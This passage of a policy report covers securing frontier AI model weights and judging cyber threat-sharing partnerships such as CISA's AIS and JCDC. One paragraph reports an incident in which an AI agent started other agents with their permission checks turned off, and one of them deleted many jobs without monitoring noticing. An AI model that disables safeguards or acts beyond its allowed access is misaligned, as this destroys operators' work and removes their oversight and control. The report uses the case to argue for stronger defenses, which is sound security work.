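A criminal case at OpenAI illustrates how hard this is. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors allege that the engineer hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around September 28. OpenAI staff found it about two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. Prosecutors say security staff later found a similar device and the engineer's wallet in an unattended bag.

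Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The defense has asked the public to withhold judgment, and no court has tested the evidence. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

If the allegations are true, confidential computing and data caps would not have helped. Locked rooms and routine searches for unauthorized devices are the main defenses against a hidden recorder. RAND recommends them at SL3 and above for places that hold weights. Executives' meeting rooms should have the same protection, since people discuss research plans and security weaknesses there.

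AI agents are a newer kind of insider risk. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of this, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. An agent that quietly copied files would have been much harder to notice, so two-person approval should cover agents as well as people.

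### What SL5 would involve

RAND concluded in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. Participants include AI developers, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

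Thiergart and colleagues wrote the group's first draft standard, which adds to NIST's catalog of security controls. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves" on a network with no connection to the outside world. The enclaves run only approved and signed software and have physical limits on outgoing data. Each enclave stays in one building, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out of the racks.

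This could rule out training one model across several distant data centers, which the draft lists as an open question. It also doesn't suit a public chatbot. The task force mainly has in mind a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research and gets more value from that than it would from selling the model as a product.

### What governments can contribute

An intelligence agency can warn developers about foreign attackers and check job candidates against records that employers aren't allowed to see. Its testers also know how state hackers work, which makes their practice attacks more realistic than a commercial firm's.

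Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, treat such help as the lightest of four options. They studied seven US security programs in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Voluntary cooperation would burden companies least but improve security only in places. An industry certificate would do somewhat more. A federal purchasing program modeled on FedRAMP would be stronger still, but developers could avoid it by not selling to the government. Mandatory standards, with inspections and penalties, would protect best against attacks by nation-states but cost the industry most.

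Plans for high-security data centers are at an early stage. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards, and NIST responded with a draft in July 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare the threats to AI data centers with existing protections to find gaps. Comments on the draft closed on September 25. The agenda for a NIST workshop in July (NIST, 2026) also included a RAND standard for SL3 and the task force's work on SL5.

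IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues for acting now because operators are building data centers at an unprecedented rate. Shielded walls and separate networks are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add later, so a developer planning a site for 2028 should probably work from the drafts instead of waiting for the final versions.

### Laws that reach the weights directly

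The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice adds some detail, and developers can use it to show compliance. Signatories must state which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders, and report any serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

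California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their framework. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promises less can comply more easily. It counts a theft of weights as a reportable incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft might not have to report it under this law.

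The US defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to include them in its contracts. Developers with no defense business would be unaffected.

None of these laws requires a particular RAND level. A company could satisfy all three with protections that a capable state would get through.

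### Whether the highest level needs the state

The best argument for state help is that a company can interview a job candidate's references but cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has been in contact with the candidate. Thiergart and colleagues designed five tiers of vetting as the strongest version a private employer could manage, and still doubt that it would be enough. They suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers to fill the gap. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

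Besides spending on guards and buildings, SL5 would require isolation, which slows research, and strict vetting, which shrinks the pool of researchers. Many of the people who build frontier models are not US citizens and would normally be ineligible for an American security clearance. Mitch and colleagues warn that stringent rules could also keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness. These are good reasons to reserve SL5 for the few models whose theft would be a national security problem.

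Secrecy is harder to limit because a developer can't safely publish the details of its defenses, but if it publishes almost nothing, customers and lawmakers can't check its claims. Independent inspectors with access to the full details could report whether the developer meets its stated security level without revealing how.

Some people will also worry about the government providing the protection. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and it warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets. An agency that vets a developer's staff and guards its buildings would have considerable leverage in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The task force's draft partly avoids this by letting the company's own security chief approve its facilities, but this leaves the company judging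 its own security.

Congress could reduce the risk by assigning employee vetting and threat warnings to an agency that has no say over which models a company may release, and by letting rejected employees appeal. Neither job requires the government to hold a copy of the weights.

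## Judging whether a partnership improves security

A company can test a cap on outgoing data by trying to get past it, but a partnership is harder to test because its successes happen elsewhere, often as attacks that fail without anyone noticing. Most partnerships therefore report what they can easily count, such as members, papers and meetings. These counts measure activity, and they can all rise without making anyone safer.

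In January 2026, CISA told Congress that it had triaged more than 30,000 cyber incidents the year before and helped over 4,000 victims, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). Those figures measure how much work the agency did. To judge results, Congress would also need to know how much sooner those victims recovered because of CISA's help.

### From activity to outcomes

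An evaluator should start by naming the outcome a partnership is supposed to change, and for whom. The evaluator should then record the current level of that outcome before the work begins, as Gold Eagle's critics wanted the government to do. The evaluation also needs a comparison with similar organizations outside the partnership and an estimate of the cost, including members' staff time.

| Outcome | Data needed | What can mislead |
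|---|---|---|
| Faster patches | Dates when the maintainer received the report, released a fix, and each operator installed it | Counting fixes that nobody has installed |
| Earlier warnings | Times when the first victim noticed the attack, the warning arrived, and the attack reached each recipient | Counting warnings that recipients already had from a commercial service |
| Attacks prevented | Break-ins at members and at similar non-members, before and after joining | Members often have better security teams to begin with |
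| Less damage | Hours from break-in to discovery, and from discovery to normal service | Better detection can make the number of recorded incidents rise |

Prevented attacks matter most but are the hardest to measure. Suppose one in ten rural hospitals has a serious break-in each year, and a partnership halves that rate. By a standard calculation, an evaluator would need about 430 hospitals in the partnership and 430 outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the partnership couldn't admit every hospital at once, it could choose the first members by lottery, which would make the two groups comparable.

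Few partnerships have that many similar members, so warning times are usually a more practical measure. A single attack that reaches 50 members gives the evaluator 50 warning times. Without a record of when its warnings arrived, a partnership probably cannot show that they helped.

### Why companies share too little

Suppose ten companies face the same attackers. When one of them shares a report of an attack, it loses 3 units of value through staff time, legal advice and risk to its reputation. The report is worth 1 unit to that company, perhaps because another member spots something it missed, and 1 to each of the other nine. As a group, the ten companies are 7 units better off, but the company that shared is 2 units worse off.

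If all ten share, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But a company that free-rides, as economists call it, by staying silent while the other nine share gains 9 and loses nothing. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody shares and everyone gets zero.

The table shows how different rules change the choice for one company when the other nine share.

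| Rule | Net gain if it shares | Net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 7 | 9 |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of sharing from 3 to 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Reciprocity: only companies that share receive reports | 7 | 0 |
| Duty to report, with an expected penalty of 3 | 7 | 6 |

In this example, legal protection leads a company to share a report only if it lowers the cost of sharing below 1, the report's value to that company. The protection must also be reliable. If the company sees a 30% chance that its protection will fail, the expected cost rises from 0.5 to 1.25 and the company stops sharing. This is one reason the repeated short extensions of the 2015 information-sharing law could discourage newcomers even if the law rarely lapses.

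Reciprocity has the largest effect in the table, but it is hard to start. Sharing leaves a company better off only if at least three others also share. Reciprocity also excludes a small hospital that has nothing to contribute, though sending it the reports would cost almost nothing.

A duty to report depends on enforcement. With a fine of 10, regulators would have to catch more than one in five of the companies that don't report before the expected fine exceeded the cost of sharing. Even then, a company might comply by filing a report that is of no use to anyone.

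In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model how sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money. Without suitable incentives, however, each company tries to free-ride on the others' spending. Companies that share also spend less on their own security, so sharing does not always make them safer. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, by contrast, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries (*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005). Both papers are theoretical, so an evaluator should check what members spend on their own defenses after joining.

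### Ten years of automated sharing

The best-documented test of voluntary sharing is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA created in 2016. It passes threat indicators, such as the internet addresses attackers use, directly between participants' computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited it repeatedly.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
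| Participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 audit found that sharing through CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service fell by 93% in the two years to 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. This was largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. CISA paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 and did not tell the auditors why. It also could not tell them what AIS cost, because it had not kept the records.

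The recovery in 2024 came largely from one contributor. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that a cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without that company's indicators, the year's total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

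CISA officials put the average running cost at $1 million a month. If the cost was the same in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to $1.20 in 2024. That drop mostly reflects one new contributor and would reverse if that company left, though a manager could present it as a huge gain in efficiency.

The audits are good evidence about participation but weak evidence about security. The auditors did not measure how many indicators were new to recipients or how many attacks the indicators stopped. They asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten responded, all private organizations. Those interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had left or ignored the request might well have answered differently.

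### Two views of JCDC

JCDC, CISA's channel for working with companies, has had more favorable reviews. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024) counted 321 partners and reported consistent praise in briefings from officials, trade groups and industry. They particularly praised the fast exchange of intelligence after Russia invaded Ukraine and the response to a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

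The committee also found that JCDC still needed clear criteria for membership nearly three years after it opened. It asked CISA to write them within 60 days, concentrate on live incidents instead of policy, and test its coordination at least twice a year. CISA (2024) replied that JCDC had already made significant progress toward a more operational focus.

Some participants were much less happy, and told Politico that JCDC was mismanaged, slow to act on tips and short of technical experts, according to The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared JCDC with other efforts and found that bureaucratic problems confused participants and hampered information sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*).

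These accounts can all be true, because a partnership may perform well in a famous emergency and badly in an ordinary week. But the official review relied on briefings, the complaints came from unnamed people, and neither source provides response times. JCDC could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how long it took to act on each tip, with the names removed.

### How far this evidence carries over to AI

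Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary cyber threats. GAO's November 2026 report, the most recent official study of AI, relies on existing research, interviews and expert opinion, so it does not supply the missing evidence on AI. It offers 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more consistent security requirements.

GAO also reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI attacks or defends systems. A partnership will therefore have trouble proving that its AI tools improve defense. Assessments of the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure are also lagging. In February 2026, officials expected to finish acting on an earlier GAO recommendation about these assessments at the end of March 2027.

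The lessons about incentives probably carry over well to AI, because AI companies have lawyers, competitors and reputations like other companies, and a new AI sharing center could easily come to depend on one contributor. The lessons about what to share are less applicable. A computer can automatically block a known internet address, but an attacker can reword a malicious prompt in thousands of ways, so a list of past prompts would soon be out of date.

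AIS needed many participants because any of them might see an attack first. But when a weakness is in a widely used model, its developer may be able to protect every customer, so a group of 20 that includes the developer could achieve more than a group of 300 that doesn't. A warning that arrived a day after the first attack was often useful when attackers worked by hand, but it may be too late if AI agents are attacking hundreds of targets at once.

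### What cuts have done to capacity

Even a well-designed partnership needs people to read the reports. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of CISA's workforce, have left since President Trump returned to office. JCDC was hit especially hard in July 2025, when a contract expired and its support staff from one firm fell from more than 100 to 10. Cybersecurity Dive reported that JCDC had few federal employees of its own and relied on these contractors for everyday work, including contact with other agencies.

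CISA says of its workforce cuts that it is eliminating waste and returning to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure. The White House also resented what it saw as the agency's part in suppressing conservative views, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025).

These reasons explain some cuts better than others. An administration that objects to CISA's work on misinformation can consistently end it, but that objection doesn't explain the loss at JCDC, which works on hacking. The department failed to renew the contract there in time, and one person familiar with the matter said CISA was still waiting for approval of a one-year extension. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Proposed CISA Cuts Spark Alarm Among Cybersecurity Experts* reports that the administration later proposed to eliminate stakeholder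 coordination and council management as well. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the new private councils the department set up in July 2026, because CISA has to appoint their members.

States and cities lost support too. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs, had long used federal money to give them free help. In March 2025, CISA cut about $10 million from this center and a related one for elections, saying it wanted to remove redundancies and focus on critical work. CISA's remaining agreement with the nonprofit ended that September. CISA said it would support states directly through grants, free tools and advice, while the center began charging for membership.

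A membership fee is a fair way to pay for a service but works badly for shared warnings. Adding a town to a mailing list costs very little, and a town that leaves over the fee can no longer alert the others. The smallest members are the most likely to leave, and they would have the most trouble replacing what they lose.

CISA has started to rebuild. In September 2026 it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance and was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Nobody has measured how much the cuts reduced protection, which is why several Democratic lawmakers asked GAO to investigate. GAO should look at response times as well as headcount, because 250 new employees cannot immediately replace the contacts and experience of the people who left.

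### Voluntary partnership or binding rules

One argument for voluntary partnership is that companies share information more candidly when the law doesn't require them to. A security engineer who trusts the recipient will pass on an unconfirmed suspicion on the first day, while a company under a legal duty will have its lawyers write the report. *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026) reports that, according to Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, some companies already hesitate to call the bureau because they wrongly believe it passes information to regulators. A real threat of penalties could make companies even more guarded.

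Rules also take up the time of people who are needed elsewhere. During an attack, the few employees who understand the damaged system have to repair it and help write the required reports. Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*). A voluntary group can also start discussing a new kind of AI attack right away, without waiting for a legal definition.

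The first argument for binding rules is that some companies never volunteer. AIS was free and came with legal protection, yet in 2024, after eight years, it had only 87 participants outside the federal government. This is roughly what we would expect from the free-riding example. Much of the harm from a break-in also falls on people who have no say in the company's decision, such as a hospital's patients, so a choice that makes sense for the company can be bad for others.

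Binding rules also make it possible to track security adoption and attacks. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, an older GAO review found that no agency responsible for a critical infrastructure sector had adequate measures of how many organizations used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and officials blamed the framework's voluntary nature. If reporting is optional, reports might fall because there are fewer attacks or because organizations are less willing to admit them.

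Research on mandatory reporting has mixed results. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different times at which US states passed these laws to estimate their effect. With data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. However, those laws require companies to notify customers but do not require them to share technical details with a government agency. Laube and Böhme (2016) modeled reports to authorities in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*. They found that it may be difficult to set penalties that produce a net benefit, because an auditor cannot distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it.

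CISA's mandatory incident-reporting rule, which the agency was finalizing in September 2026, may allow a better comparison (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If CISA records how many reports it receives now, how complete they are and how quickly it turns them into warnings, researchers could later see what mandatory reporting changed. Meanwhile, the White House is still trying to increase voluntary sharing, and on December 7 it told regulators to look for ways to encourage companies to share more (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

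A narrow duty to report seems justified for serious incidents that are easy to define and that harm outsiders, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an attack that shuts down a hospital. Requiring reports of weight theft would cost the economy little, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Near misses, early suspicions and advice are better left to voluntary sharing, preferably with an office that has no power to punish the sender.

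### A scorecard

Members, funders and journalists can use this scorecard once a year. The first three rows deserve the most weight. If a partnership has no data for them, its value is unproven, even if it does well on the other rows.

| What to check | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Publishes the time from a report to an installed fix, and the time is falling | Publishes only the number of flaws found |
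| Warnings | Most arrive before the attack reaches the recipient | Members usually read about attacks in the news first |
| Comparison | Has figures from before it started or from similar non-members | Credits itself with every improvement |
| Contributors | Would still be useful if its largest contributor left | One member supplies most of the information |
| Reciprocity | Most members able to share have done so in the past year | Most members only receive |
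| Membership | Includes the model developers and cloud companies that can fix the problem | Has a long list of members but not those companies |
| Feedback | Tells senders what happened to their reports | Reports disappear without a reply |
| Small operators | A town or rural hospital can act on a notice the same day | Notices assume a large security team |
| Capacity | Has funded staff for the next year and keeps up with reports | Depends on a contract about to expire, or has a growing queue |
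| Legal terms | Members know in writing what protects them, including if a law lapses | Lawyers have to work it out during an incident |
| Exercises | Sets pass criteria beforehand and retests whatever failed | Repeats the same exercise and finds the same problems |
| Outside review | Evaluators can see the data and interview members who left | Relies on praise from current members |
| Willingness to stop | Has closed or changed something that did not work | Has never ended a project |
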